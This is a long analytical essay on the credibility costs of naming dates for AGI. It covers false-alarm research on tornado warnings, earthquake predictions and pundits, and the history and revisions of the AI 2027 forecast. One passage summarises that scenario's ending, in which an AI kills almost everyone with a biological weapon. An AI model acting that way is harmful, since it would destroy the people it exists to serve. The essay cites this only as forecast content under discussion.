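When a researcher moves to a frontier lab, the research nonprofit they leave bears the most direct loss. The 2025 analysis counted ten technical staff at Redwood Research and 19 at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, so one departure could remove 5% to 10% of the team. As with burnout, the loss is worst when a research lead leaves. Research nonprofits therefore have a reason not to persuade their staff that only labs matter, but they can avoid doing so without giving a later date for AGI. Benton and Bengio both warn that time is short, yet Benton chose to work outside the labs and Bengio urges others to do the same.

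Training programmes may benefit from the same move. MATS counts alumni at Anthropic and OpenAI in the same total as those at METR and Redwood, and well-known employers probably help it attract applicants. If a fellow joins a nonprofit and leaves for a lab a year later, the programme can still count the fellow as working on AI safety. The programme's share of the loss in the earlier inequality may therefore be zero or even negative. The donors who paid for the training have in effect subsidized recruitment for a company that could have afforded it.

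Evaluators can lose technical staff to labs, but they can also gain from people moving the other way. They need people who know how labs work, and METR got one when Benton left Anthropic. Campaigns employ fewer technical researchers, so they have less to lose, and they may even benefit if insiders later quit in public. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of attention to AI risk after Coxon left, although company leaders' calls for a slowdown added to it.

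When safety researchers join frontier labs, the public loses some of its independent critics. Before Carlsmith joined Anthropic, they agreed that he would need its approval only for public writing about his work there. He can write freely about other subjects, including AI, as long as he makes clear that he is speaking for himself. These terms are generous, but he still expects informal pressure, confidential information and lack of time to limit what he writes, and he accepts that readers may now treat his views differently. Other employees may not have negotiated similar terms. Anthropic also used to have secret non-disparagement agreements with some people, but it has stopped using them and no longer enforces the old ones.

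Chandar and Frazier worry that society will lose the expertise it needs to govern AI as professors and students leave for AI companies. A regulator checking a lab's safety claims needs people who understand the technology and don't own shares in the lab. Money could also weaken the independence of those who stay outside the labs, since a safety nonprofit might have to ask a researcher it lost to a lab for a grant. One commenter fears that donations from newly rich Anthropic employees will favour technical research that suits AI companies over campaigns against them.

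## What false alarms do to a warner's credibility

People can abandon doctorates, burn out or move to labs before anyone knows whether a forecast was right. A false alarm can damage the warner's credibility only after the forecast date has passed, and the defence based on long-run interests depends on people then holding the miss against the warner. Evidence from weather forecasting, punditry and charities suggests that they often don't.

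### Tornado warnings

About three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms, largely because forecasters can't yet tell reliably which storms will produce a tornado. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that they killed and injured more people where a larger share of warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share, roughly the typical gap between an area and the average, raised expected deaths by 12–29% and injuries by 14–32%. Casualty records don't show what people did when they heard the warning, however.

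For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues surveyed 804 residents by phone within about a month of 17 severe weather events between 2008 and 2010. Their estimates imply that when a county's false-alarm rate is ten percentage points higher, the odds that a resident takes any protective action are about 18% lower, and the odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing are about 39% lower.

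Yet residents had little idea how often warnings were false alarms. About 65% rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 out of 10, where 1 meant "never", although the true rate was above 50% in most of these places. Their ratings also didn't predict whether they took action. People may pick up their neighbours' habits without counting false alarms themselves. The counties may also have differed in some other way, which is hard to rule out because the 804 residents lived in only 17 places, each with a single false-alarm rate. Only 11% of the households in the sample took part, and Trainor and colleagues urge significant caution about the result.

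Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no cry-wolf effect for tornado warnings. They surveyed about 4,000 people online in 12 southeastern states. In the average participant's county, almost 90% of tornado warnings over the previous five years had been false, but participants put the figure at 39%. The true rate didn't predict whether they said they had acted on a warning. Those who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had acted, which nobody has explained. When asked how a false alarm would affect them, 58% said they would be more likely to listen next time and follow directions, and 44% said they would be more critical. Their main feelings when no tornado came were relief and gratitude.

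### Why the results differ

The southeastern surveys were large enough to detect an effect the size of the one in the phone survey. Their margins of error suggest that a ten-point rise in the false-alarm rate lowers the odds of action by about 6% at most, while the phone survey implied 18%. One likely reason for the difference is that Lim and colleagues adjusted for participants' home state, which removes some regional differences that could have distorted the earlier result. Another is that false alarms were very common in the Southeast. For about 30% of participants, every recent warning in their county had been false, and someone who has already seen nine out of ten warnings fail may not react much to another failure.

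The studies also measured different things. Trainor and colleagues asked about a storm from the past few weeks, while Lim and colleagues relied on older memories and counted collecting supplies as action. Death tolls can also differ from survey results, because a few people who ignore a warning can greatly increase the number killed while barely changing the average survey answer.

False alarms probably make some people less responsive. But participants in the Southeast still rated tornado alerts about 65% accurate, so a warning service can be wrong most of the time without losing most of its audience. The defence depends on false alarms damaging credibility much more than this.

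### Putting a number on the warning

An experiment can vary the false-alarm rate while keeping everything else the same. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants managed road maintenance for a town. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) reports that on each of 60 simulated nights, 354 students could spend $1,000 on salting the roads or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. Salting was therefore cheaper on average whenever the chance of freezing was above 20%. Most of the students had a computerized adviser, which recommended salting at a different threshold for each group.

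| Adviser recommends salt when the chance of freezing is at least | Recommendations | False alarms | Freezes missed, out of 18 | Average trust, from 1 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 2.33 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 2.63 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 2.74 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 2.76 |

The adviser with the best threshold, 20%, was wrong in 64% of its recommendations, so a high false-alarm rate doesn't prove exaggeration. Trust fell as false alarms became more common, but by less than half a point across the range tested. That range was narrow, so the experiment doesn't show how people would treat an adviser who was wrong 95% of the time.

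In an experiment on freeze warnings, lowering the false-alarm rate from 64% to 60% made no significant difference to participants' trust, their decisions or how closely they followed the advice. When participants were also told the probability of freezing, they made better decisions and followed the advice more closely. This is good evidence for announcing "28% by 2029" rather than just "2029".

Stating a probability can also make people complacent. In an earlier experiment, LeClerc found that when the chance of freezing was around 20% and salting was the right choice, people who saw the probability salted less often than people who saw only the forecast temperature. A safety organization that honestly says "20%" may likewise leave its audience unconcerned. Stating the probability protects its reputation later but may cost it donations now, so the organization has a selfish reason to leave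 the number out.

### From storms to a single date

Residents learn within an hour or so whether a tornado has come, and they hear many warnings over the years, while a forecast of AGI by a certain year gives them one result after a long wait. The weather service also predicts many tornadoes correctly, and residents have no other official service. An organization whose forecast year passes without AGI can't point to an earlier arrival of AGI that it predicted, and its donors can give to a rival instead.

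Scepticism is also less dangerous when there is plenty of time. In Carnation, Washington, where a warning siren has repeatedly gone off by mistake, a resident told Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. Waiting could be fatal in an emergency. But someone who spends a month checking the evidence for an AGI forecast loses little, and may make the forecaster more careful.

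Iben Browning's 1990 earthquake forecast is a closer comparison. Browning, a business consultant described as a retired climatologist, gave a fifty-fifty chance of a major earthquake on the New Madrid fault, in the central United States, on 3 December. Scientists attacked the forecast for months beforehand. An October headline collected in Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory's *Case Studies in Earth & Environmental Science Journalism* was "Scientists Rip Record of Earthquake Predictor". The day passed without an earthquake.

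Major and Atwood, in *Changes in media credibility when a predicted disaster doesn't happen*, found that after Browning's earthquake prediction failed, some people rated the news reports about it as less believable, but others rated them as more believable. The Encyclopedia of Arkansas's *December 3, 1990* even credits Browning with making the region more aware of earthquakes and better prepared for them.

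In 1998, the Southeast Missourian's *Quake rattle and roll region's residents not shook up by earthquake threat* reported that people remembered that nothing had happened and weren't very worried about a major earthquake. The newspaper called the forecast a "doomsday prediction" and left the fifty-fifty odds out of the story's opening. Residents may have been just as relaxed before 1990, so we can't blame Browning for their lack of concern. But if he did contribute to it, he hurt the region and the seismologists trying to prepare it, many of whom had opposed him. Meanwhile, an advertisement reproduced in *Responses to Iben Browning's Prediction of a 1990 New Madrid, Missouri, Earthquake* (Spence, Herrmann and colleagues) offered a long video interview with him and a report for $99.

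A single false alarm should often do little damage to a forecaster's reputation, but it should do much more if the forecast was confident. Suppose a listener finds two forecasters equally credible, one who gives AGI a 28% chance of arriving by a certain date and one who gives it 5%. If the date passes without AGI, the listener should lower the chance that the first forecaster had the better estimate from 50% to about 43%. If the first forecaster had said 80%, that chance should fall to about 17%.

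### Pundits who were wrong

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested whether inaccurate experts lose their audience. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who commented or gave advice on politics and economics for a living. Better-known experts tended to be less accurate. Those who explained everything with one big idea forecast worse than those who drew on many, but they also sounded more confident, which suits television. The correlation shows that inaccuracy is compatible with a successful public career. It doesn't show that mistakes make people famous, and fame may make experts overconfident.

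Experts whose forecasts failed rarely concluded their theory was wrong. Some said they had been right about everything except the timing. Others said the event had almost happened, or that something outside their theory had prevented it. Some also argued they had made "the right mistake", because underestimating the danger would have been worse.

Someone who predicted AGI by 2028 can make all of these excuses, and they can be true. If AGI arrives in 2031, that would support much of what the forecaster said about 2028. The adviser with the 20% threshold in the salting experiment made the right mistake 29 times. To tell a fair excuse from a convenient one, the audience needs to know what the forecaster said beforehand. A forecaster who gave a 20% chance and explained why that was enough to act on can reasonably defend a false alarm, but one who said AGI was certain can't.

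### Supporters after a failed date

Committed supporters might be the most forgiving of a false alarm. The classic source for this idea is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and their assistants secretly joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area woman who predicted a catastrophic flood for 21 December 1954. According to the book, when no flood came, members who had given up a lot for their belief and had each other's support became more eager to win converts. Festinger used the case to support his theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people try to reduce the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs.

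Thomas Kelly disputes this account in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), which draws on newly unsealed papers from the study. He found that the group had already been seeking converts before the date, that Martin recanted, and that members soon gave up their beliefs. He also found that the researchers had interfered; Riecken, for example, had posed as a spiritual authority. If Kelly is right, the most famous evidence that followers cling to a failed prediction instead suggests that they leave.

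AGI forecasts rest on evidence that outsiders can examine, so the case is relevant only to how followers react when a date passes. Even there, most supporters of safety organizations have reasons for their support that would still hold if a forecast date proved wrong. A donor who thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone this century has nearly as much reason to give in 2029 as in 2026. But someone who left university because of a forecast for 2028 has more cause to feel misled. Supporters may also leave without complaining, and the organizers of a campaign that keeps recruiting new ones will hardly notice the loss.

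### Spillover between charities

Charity scandals offer a rough test of how often outsiders blame a whole field for one member's mistake. In February 2018, newspapers reported that Oxfam staff had paid for sex in Haiti after the 2010 earthquake. Later that month, Oxfam's chief executive told members of Parliament that about 7,000 regular donors had cancelled, which suggests that donors can single out the organization responsible.

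Trust in other charities may have suffered too, but probably not by much. The Charity Commission for England and Wales surveys public trust in charities, and its *Trust in Charities* (2018) reported an average of 5.5 out of 10, down from 5.7 in 2016. The average had fallen much further between 2014 and 2016, from 6.7 to 5.7, when several charities faced criticism for aggressive fundraising and a prominent children's charity, Kids Company, collapsed. Repeated failures by different charities may therefore damage a sector more than one notorious case. But these are only before-and-after averages, and other events could have moved them.

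Lower trust also doesn't necessarily mean smaller donations. The Charities Aid Foundation estimated that people in the UK gave £10.3 billion in 2017 and £10.1 billion in 2018. Some donors who left Oxfam may have given to another charity instead.

People generally judge an honest mistake less harshly than misconduct, so the spillover from a wrong AGI date could be even smaller than the spillover from a scandal. But British charities include hospices, donkey sanctuaries and opera companies, which few people would confuse. Safety organizations are far more alike and often make the same claim, so outsiders may find them harder to tell apart. A safety organization that publicly gave a later date would have the best chance of escaping the blame, and might even gain donors from those that didn't.

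### Officials and funders

Officials who ignore a warning can do great harm because they decide for everyone else. In 2014, the National Weather Service warned Atlanta of a snowstorm, but officials who remembered earlier false alarms kept schools and government offices open. Everyday Psych's *Weather People Psychology*, citing LeClerc and Joslyn, reports that about a million motorists then tried to leave the city at once, and the traffic jam lasted 18 hours. The earlier false alarms mainly hurt the motorists, not the forecasters.

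But officials know that people will blame them for a disaster they failed to prevent. In 1976, the authorities in Guadeloupe evacuated the area around the volcano La Soufrière, and the major eruption they feared never came. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* notes that later judgements found the evacuation justified, whereas failures to warn people before other eruptions, such as Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia, brought lasting criticism. It also argues that people are most likely to stop complying when they take each alert as a yes-or-no prediction. A safety organization that tells a minister "the risk is now high enough to prepare for" should therefore lose less credibility from a false alarm than one that says "AGI will arrive in 2028".

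An institution can also become too afraid of false alarms. The US weather service tried harder to reduce them after 2011, when a tornado killed 158 people in Joplin, Missouri. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that the average notice before a tornado fell from 15 minutes in 2011 to eight in 2015. Severely punishing safety organizations for naming a date too early could delay their warnings in the same way.

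We have less evidence about large funders. They resemble the road managers in the salting experiment more than residents of tornado areas, because they see many recommendations, spend their own money on them and can compare the results. That should make them better at noticing exaggeration. But the road managers learned every morning whether it had frozen, while a funder who backs an organization because of a forecast for 2030 may have to renew the grant several times before learning whether the forecast was right.

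## AI 2027 and who is blamed if its date passes

We may soon see how outsiders treat a failed date in AI safety itself, because the field's best-known forecast has a year in its title. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on 3 April 2025, is a detailed story about the next few years of AI. In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain fully automates coding early in 2027. Its AI then improves itself so quickly that by the end of the year it is superintelligent, meaning much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. In one of the story's two endings, the company keeps racing against China, and in 2030 AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and makes its AI safe.

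Kokotajlo and his coauthors called AI 2027 their best guess and said they were aiming for predictive accuracy, though they also described it as one of many possible futures. It contains several dated predictions, and some could be wrong while others are right. For example, AI could take over coding on time but become superintelligent years late. The scenario places human extinction in 2030, so people still being alive on 1 January 2028 would not disprove that part.

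### How 2027 got into the title

Eli Lifland, who coauthored AI 2027, said in a podcast interview (AXRP's *50*, 2026) that 2027 was roughly Kokotajlo's median when they started writing in early 2024. By February 2025 Kokotajlo had moved to 2028, largely because of an argument that Lifland and Nikola Jurković were developing. Lifland's median for AGI at publication was 2031. They kept the 2027 date because moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting, and Lifland said that everyone on the team still saw 2027 as the most likely year or close to it. In November 2025 they added a note to the website saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians had been somewhat later.

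This history doesn't support the charge of deliberate exaggeration, because the date began as the lead author's honest estimate. But it doesn't fit the long-run defence very well either. That defence assumes that an organization will go to some trouble to protect its credibility, and here the team kept a date four years before Lifland's median to avoid the trouble of rewriting. The team did take other precautions, such as writing two endings, partly because a single ending might have made them look more confident than they were.

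The AI 2027 team chose the title by survey. Kokotajlo's first choice was "What 2027 Looks Like", a nod to his 2021 blog post "What 2026 Looks Like", which turned out to be surprisingly accurate. He had promised a sequel to that post, but as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains, OpenAI then hired him and limited what he could say in public. His next choices were "Crunchtime 2027" and "What Superintelligence Looks Like". Others persuaded him that the title should be short and include "27". He now thinks that, of his three choices, only "What Superintelligence Looks Like" would have been better. Someone else objected to that title because the scenario has only about seven paragraphs on what superintelligence looks like, and almost all of it is about when powerful AI will arrive.

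The title "AI 2027" gives a year without a probability, and a missed date discredits a confident forecast much more than a tentative one. If readers take the title to mean that AGI in 2027 was nearly certain, the authors will lose credibility for a confidence they never had, though they did choose the title.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned about AI for more than two decades and cowrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. His post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025) mainly criticized a grantmaker for expecting AGI too late, but in the comments he also criticized the title of AI 2027, which he saw as "sacrificing credibility come 2027 on the altar of pretending to be a prophet". He thought the authors were gaining in the short term at the expense of "more cooperative actors". He presumably meant people who avoid naming dates, since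 he said he had long been telling others to stop trading timelines as if they were star signs.

This is the weak point in premise 4 of the long-run defence. If Yudkowsky is right, AI 2027 brought its authors attention, but other people will get much of the blame if its date passes.

One author replied that the team had interviewed Yudkowsky early in the project and would probably have changed the title if he had complained before the launch. Yudkowsky hadn't complained because he didn't expect it to have any effect. So a field with a shared reputation may be able to restrain its members by asking them, which is much easier than expelling them or cutting off their funding. But someone has to ask, and in this case the person who objected most strongly kept quiet until eight months after publication.

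Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed with Yudkowsky. He argued that people who believe timelines are that short should say so loudly, to convey the urgency and to let others correct them if they turn out to be wrong. Lifland added that the website had clearly presented AI 2027 as a scenario and not a confident prediction.

Another commenter in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* thought the authors' timelines were too aggressive but that the title "AI 2027" hardly mattered. The commenter argued that nobody will hold the title against them if AI is obviously no ordinary technology by the end of 2027, and that calling the scenario "AI 2029" wouldn't have helped if AI still looks ordinary then. This seems about right for people who follow AI closely, but people who only remember the title are more likely to judge the scenario by its year.

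None of these replies shows that the authors would bear most of the harm if the forecast is wrong. Habryka's argument could still justify the title if the warning does enough good to outweigh the harm to other people.

### The forecast moves later, then earlier

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts several times since April 2025, and readers can easily mistake a switch from one milestone to another for a change in the project's views. An Automated Coder is AI good enough that a company building AGI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The Superhuman AI Researcher introduced earlier is roughly the equivalent for research staff. Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and is what the project means by AGI.

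| Forecast made in | Automated Coder, Kokotajlo's median | Automated Coder, Lifland's median | TED-AI, Kokotajlo's median | TED-AI, Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | – | – | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | – | – |

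The forecasts at first moved later. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the model that accompanied AI 2027 did. Much of the difference came from the new model's assumption that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding.

The press treated this as a retreat. *Inc.* wrote that an expert who had predicted the end of humanity in 2027 was now changing his timeline, although people survive until 2030 even in the scenario's worst ending. The AI Futures Project published a correction, but conceded that it hadn't displayed its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently. A forecaster who moved to a later date without telling anyone would have avoided these headlines. Bad publicity for honest revisions gives organizations a reason to stick with a date they no longer believe.

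In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress on quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the pace predicted in the scenario. For example, they had predicted a score of 85% on the coding test SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion they had predicted. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given a more flattering 75%, but they thought that was a worse measure.

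In the AI 2027 scenario, AI goes from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the same events would happen about 32 to 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought mid-2028 to mid-2030 was more likely, because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow. By July, further data had raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%. With no other adjustment, that pace would put the events between about August 2027 and the end of 2028.

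Meanwhile, the forecasts had started moving earlier again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their median forecasts for an Automated Coder about a year and a half earlier. Much of their evidence came from METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks AI can complete, based on the time a person would need. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of how quickly this length doubles from five and a half months to four.

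In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that events were moving 70–90% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario. Halstead's median date for an Automated Coder was January 2029, later than Kokotajlo's. Lifland's was January 2030, but his 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

The November forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 was a larger change. METR's estimates implied that AI had already sped up overall AI progress to about 1.7 times its historical rate, five months ahead of the scenario. Lifland and colleagues noted that even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive of the three, had given this less than a 4% chance three months earlier. Their update, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", has now put a second near date in front of the public.

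This date could easily fail too, since the forecasters put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%. Their forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, while the update calls for a pause. If governments or companies listen, the date will pass because the warning worked. Something similar happened with the Y2K bug, which threatened to make computers misread the year 2000. Programmers spent years fixing it, very little went wrong, and many people concluded there had never been a problem.

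### The reaction to GPT-5

Critics began calling short-timeline predictions wrong before 2027 arrived. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 after its chief executive had promoted it heavily, and many people found it disappointing. David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser for AI, called the notion of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that had been "effectively proven wrong".

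The officials treated one disappointing product as a test of a whole school of thought. No date in AI 2027's main forecast had passed, so they can't have been responding to a false alarm in the ordinary sense. Both men had also been technology investors and belonged to an administration that was wary of regulating AI, so they might have said much the same if nobody had named a year. AI 2027 may have made their argument easier to make, but we can't tell how much it affected policy.

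The journalist Garrison Lovely then interviewed 20 people who study or advocate AI safety for an article in MIT Technology Review, which he excerpts in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told him she worried that aggressive timelines were setting people up for a "boy who cried wolf" moment. She didn't think it would be fair to stop listening to someone who had given AGI only a modest chance of arriving by 2027. But she expected a large loss of credibility, which would extend to people who had never given short timelines.

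David Krueger, an AI researcher, had a similar concern. If 2027 still looks fairly normal, he expects people to feel that the whole case for worrying about AI has failed. He told Lovely that people he talks to already assume he expects dangerous systems very soon, although his case for AI safety doesn't depend on that. This assumption already does him a small amount of harm, even though he didn't make the forecast.

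Kokotajlo replied in the same article that he and his coauthors had always expected critics to declare them discredited in 2028. He thought an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would probably happen within five to ten years, and that people would then remember AI 2027 as closer to the truth than anything else available in 2025.

He may well be right about his own reputation, since a forecaster who said 2027 will look better than one who said 2060 if AGI arrives in 2030. But this doesn't answer Toner's worry. AI 2027 could lose credibility in 2028 and regain it in 2030. People who never named a year could share the loss in 2028, and they would have no forecast to be proved right later. A recovery in 2030 would also come too late for anyone who needed a minister to listen in 2028.

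People like Toner and Krueger can probably protect themselves best by being known for something other than short timelines. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Lovely that the case for AI safety "isn't about imminence", and Toner said AGI would matter enormously even if it were only possible within 30 years. A commenter quoted in *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor* wished someone prominent would publicly give long timelines while warning of extinction, so that somebody would still be credible if AGI came late. The commenter wasn't sure credibility works that way, because it often doesn't seem to elsewhere.

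Forecasters already disagree about timing but largely agree about the stakes. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 above 50%, while the researcher Ege Erdil puts it at around 20%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, yet he agrees that society needs a plan.

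### The search for a failed prediction

People were accusing AI safety advocates of crying wolf before AI 2027 came out. Shortly before it did, one writer looked at five examples of the accusation, including one by the technology columnist Kevin Roose, and found that none cited a specific prediction that had failed. She then asked on Twitter for a dated prediction of an AI catastrophe that had turned out to be wrong, and nobody sent one that met her standard.

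The closest candidates for failed predictions were proposals for regulation. In 2023 the nonprofit The Future Society proposed strict rules for a class of AI models that it thought could threaten humanity if seriously misaligned. The class included models less powerful than some that companies had already released without disaster. The writer thought this threshold was a mistake, but pointed out that recommending a precaution isn't the same as predicting a catastrophe. Someone else said the protest group StopAI had claimed that even models smaller than today's risked human extinction, and had later removed the claim from its website, but she couldn't verify this. Geoffrey Hinton, another common target, said in 2023 that AI smarter than humans would take five to 20 years, so nobody can call his prediction a failure until 2043.

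Her search doesn't show that there are no failed predictions. Fewer than 10,000 people saw her request, and most of her followers shared her side of the debate. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that Yudkowsky has made a dramatic and seemingly overconfident prediction about technology at each stage of his career. Dated predictions are also a narrow category to search, because undated warnings can't fail by missing a date.

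But the search suggests that the accusation spreads without much evidence. This weakens the long-run defence, which relies on organizations losing credibility because they exaggerated. If audiences will accuse safety advocates of crying wolf anyway, an organization gains less by not naming a date.

The writer thought the accusation would become fair if AI capable of disempowering humanity didn't arrive within ten years. She recommended that forecasters emphasize their uncertainty and that campaigners spend less time on dates and more on plans that would work if AGI came early. A commenter replied that hedged language doesn't produce urgent political action. They put the chance of doom at about 90% and were willing to accept damage to their own reputation in the other 10% of cases. That position is consistent with their estimate, but they can't accept the damage on behalf of everyone else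 in the field.

### Reconsidering in 2028

Valentine wrote the 2028 proposal partly with AI 2027 in mind. He compared it to a stop-loss order, an instruction to a broker to sell a share if it falls to a certain price, given before the owner can invent reasons for holding on. He also foresaw that if AI 2027 turned out wrong, people would have a good excuse to carry on as before, because they could say it had changed events by going viral. He wanted them to agree beforehand on how to tell a forecast that had changed events from one that was simply mistaken.

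The first objection was that 2028 is the wrong year. Habryka said that most people he knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was most likely, so about 80% of recorded predictions wouldn't be due in 2028. Another commenter thought 2032 or 2034 would be a better time to reconsider, because growth in computing power should slow substantially by around 2030 if AI hasn't transformed the world by then.

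Someone replied that outsiders could easily get a different impression. AI 2027 had its own website with animations and a popular blogger as coauthor, and ordinary people were far more likely to have seen it than forecasts for the 2030s. Habryka agreed that coverage was biased towards very short timelines. He thought there were good reasons to plan for them, but he expected many people to conclude that the field had confidently predicted AGI within a few years and to blame the field afterwards. He said he would like to help produce a similar piece with a later date.

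Another participant doubted that strategy explained much of the popularity of short forecasts. In this participant's view, they spread because they are exciting, and there is no reason to think excitement brings them the right amount of attention. Someone with good reasons to focus on early arrival should first correct for this bias, then decide how much extra weight the early dates deserve. This applies both to readers and to organizations that choose which forecasts to promote.

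Valentine's test also has an ambiguous trigger. Taken literally, the trigger is a 2028 that feels basically like mid-2025, which already looks unlikely given how far AI has advanced since then. But he also described it as more signs of growing danger without a catastrophe, which is what someone who expects AGI in 2032 would predict for 2028. A better test would name specific capabilities and dates, as AI 2027 did when it graded its own predictions.

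### What the date has cost so far

As of December 2026, the problems we can observe come from how people have interpreted the forecast. Newspapers have misreported it, its authors have spent time correcting them, and Krueger has to explain that he doesn't share its timeline. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, treats AI 2027 and Yudkowsky's book as two versions of the same claim, that superintelligence will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade, although AI 2027 has a hopeful ending and Yudkowsky dislikes putting dates on AGI. El Louadi's paper appeared less than three weeks before Yudkowsky's post.

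Nobody seems to have measured any loss of trust or donations caused by AI 2027. The large loss of credibility that Toner expects and the eventual vindication that Kokotajlo expects are both still predictions. Even next year, it may be hard to separate the effects of AI 2027 from those of other forecasts. For example, a researcher in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expected Anthropic's prediction to clearly fail by mid-2027.

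A useful study would ask people before the end of 2027 how much they trust particular safety organizations and whether they think each one predicted AGI for that year. If AGI doesn't arrive, the same people could answer again in 2028. Toner would be right to worry if trust fell as much for organizations that never named a date as for the AI Futures Project. If people can tell the organizations apart, most of the drop should be in trust in the AI Futures Project.

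### The cost of forecasting too late

Long timelines can damage credibility too. Yudkowsky, in his post, accused Open Philanthropy, then one of the largest funders of AI safety, of basing its funding on badly mistaken long timelines and low estimates of risk. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher there, had estimated in 2020 that transformative AI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2050. She defined transformative AI as software that could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast.

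Yudkowsky blamed the funder more than he blamed Cotra, because the funder had chosen whose opinions to commission and promote. He also blamed effective altruism in general and its Oxford branch in particular, so outsiders aren't the only people who blame groups for a forecast.

Several people who knew Open Philanthropy defended it. One said that most of its AI safety funding had gone to projects aimed at scenarios in which AI arrived earlier and posed more risk than Yudkowsky described. Another recalled a private talk in 2018 at which two people close to the organization took short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality. They feared that if they spoke openly, others would hear that AI was important and rush to build it without hearing that it was dangerous. If this is accurate, some of the field's public timelines may have been long because people with shorter ones kept quiet,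 which is the reverse of the incentive charge.

Cotra's forecasts also looked better than those of many people outside the field. She had predicted that companies would spend $1 billion training a single AI model by 2025. According to a commenter, superforecasters asked in 2022 expected the largest training runs to cost $35 million in 2024 and $300 million in 2050. The commenter also objected that Yudkowsky had implied dates of his own. In 2017 Yudkowsky bet at even odds that AI would kill everyone by January 2030. He answered that "I don't know" is better than a wrong forecast, and that he had told Cotra only that her timelines were too long.

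Suspecting that short timelines come from incentives or bias can itself lead a forecaster to predict too late a date. In 2021 Lifland's median was about 2060, partly because he assumed that people drawn to AI safety were biased towards short timelines. He has since had to bring it forward by decades. Todd says many people accused him in 2025 of falling for company hype, over forecasts that turned out to be too slow.

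Organizations that predict too late a date may escape blame for longer, because the error only becomes obvious once AI has advanced further than they expected. By then, other people may have lost years of preparation. The same organization can also predict too early a date in one forecast and too late a date in another. If the AI Futures Project's November forecast is right, its January medians were too late, and anyone who read in January that its experts had pushed back their timeline may still think there is more time than those experts do.

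## What organizations' own conduct shows about their beliefs

Critics who accuse an organization of deliberate exaggeration need evidence of what its leaders privately expect, not just evidence that it could exaggerate at other people's expense. Outsiders can't observe those expectations directly, but people who really expect AI to transform or end the world soon should make some unusual decisions, for example about retirement.

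### Retirement savings

Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns AI could wipe out humanity. Wong (2025) reports in *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* that Soares doesn't put money into his 401(k), an American retirement account, because he doesn't expect the world to be around. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave Wong a similar reason. By the time he could use the money, he expects AI to have automated everything, "if we're around".

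Giving up a pension can be weak evidence of sincerity, because a leader could invest the money elsewhere. Suppose a leader who secretly expects an ordinary old age skips $18,000 of contributions. At 5% a year after inflation, that money would have grown to about $61,000 in 25 years. If the leader invested it in an ordinary account instead, they would lose only the tax advantages and any employer contribution, and few journalists would check whether such an account existed.

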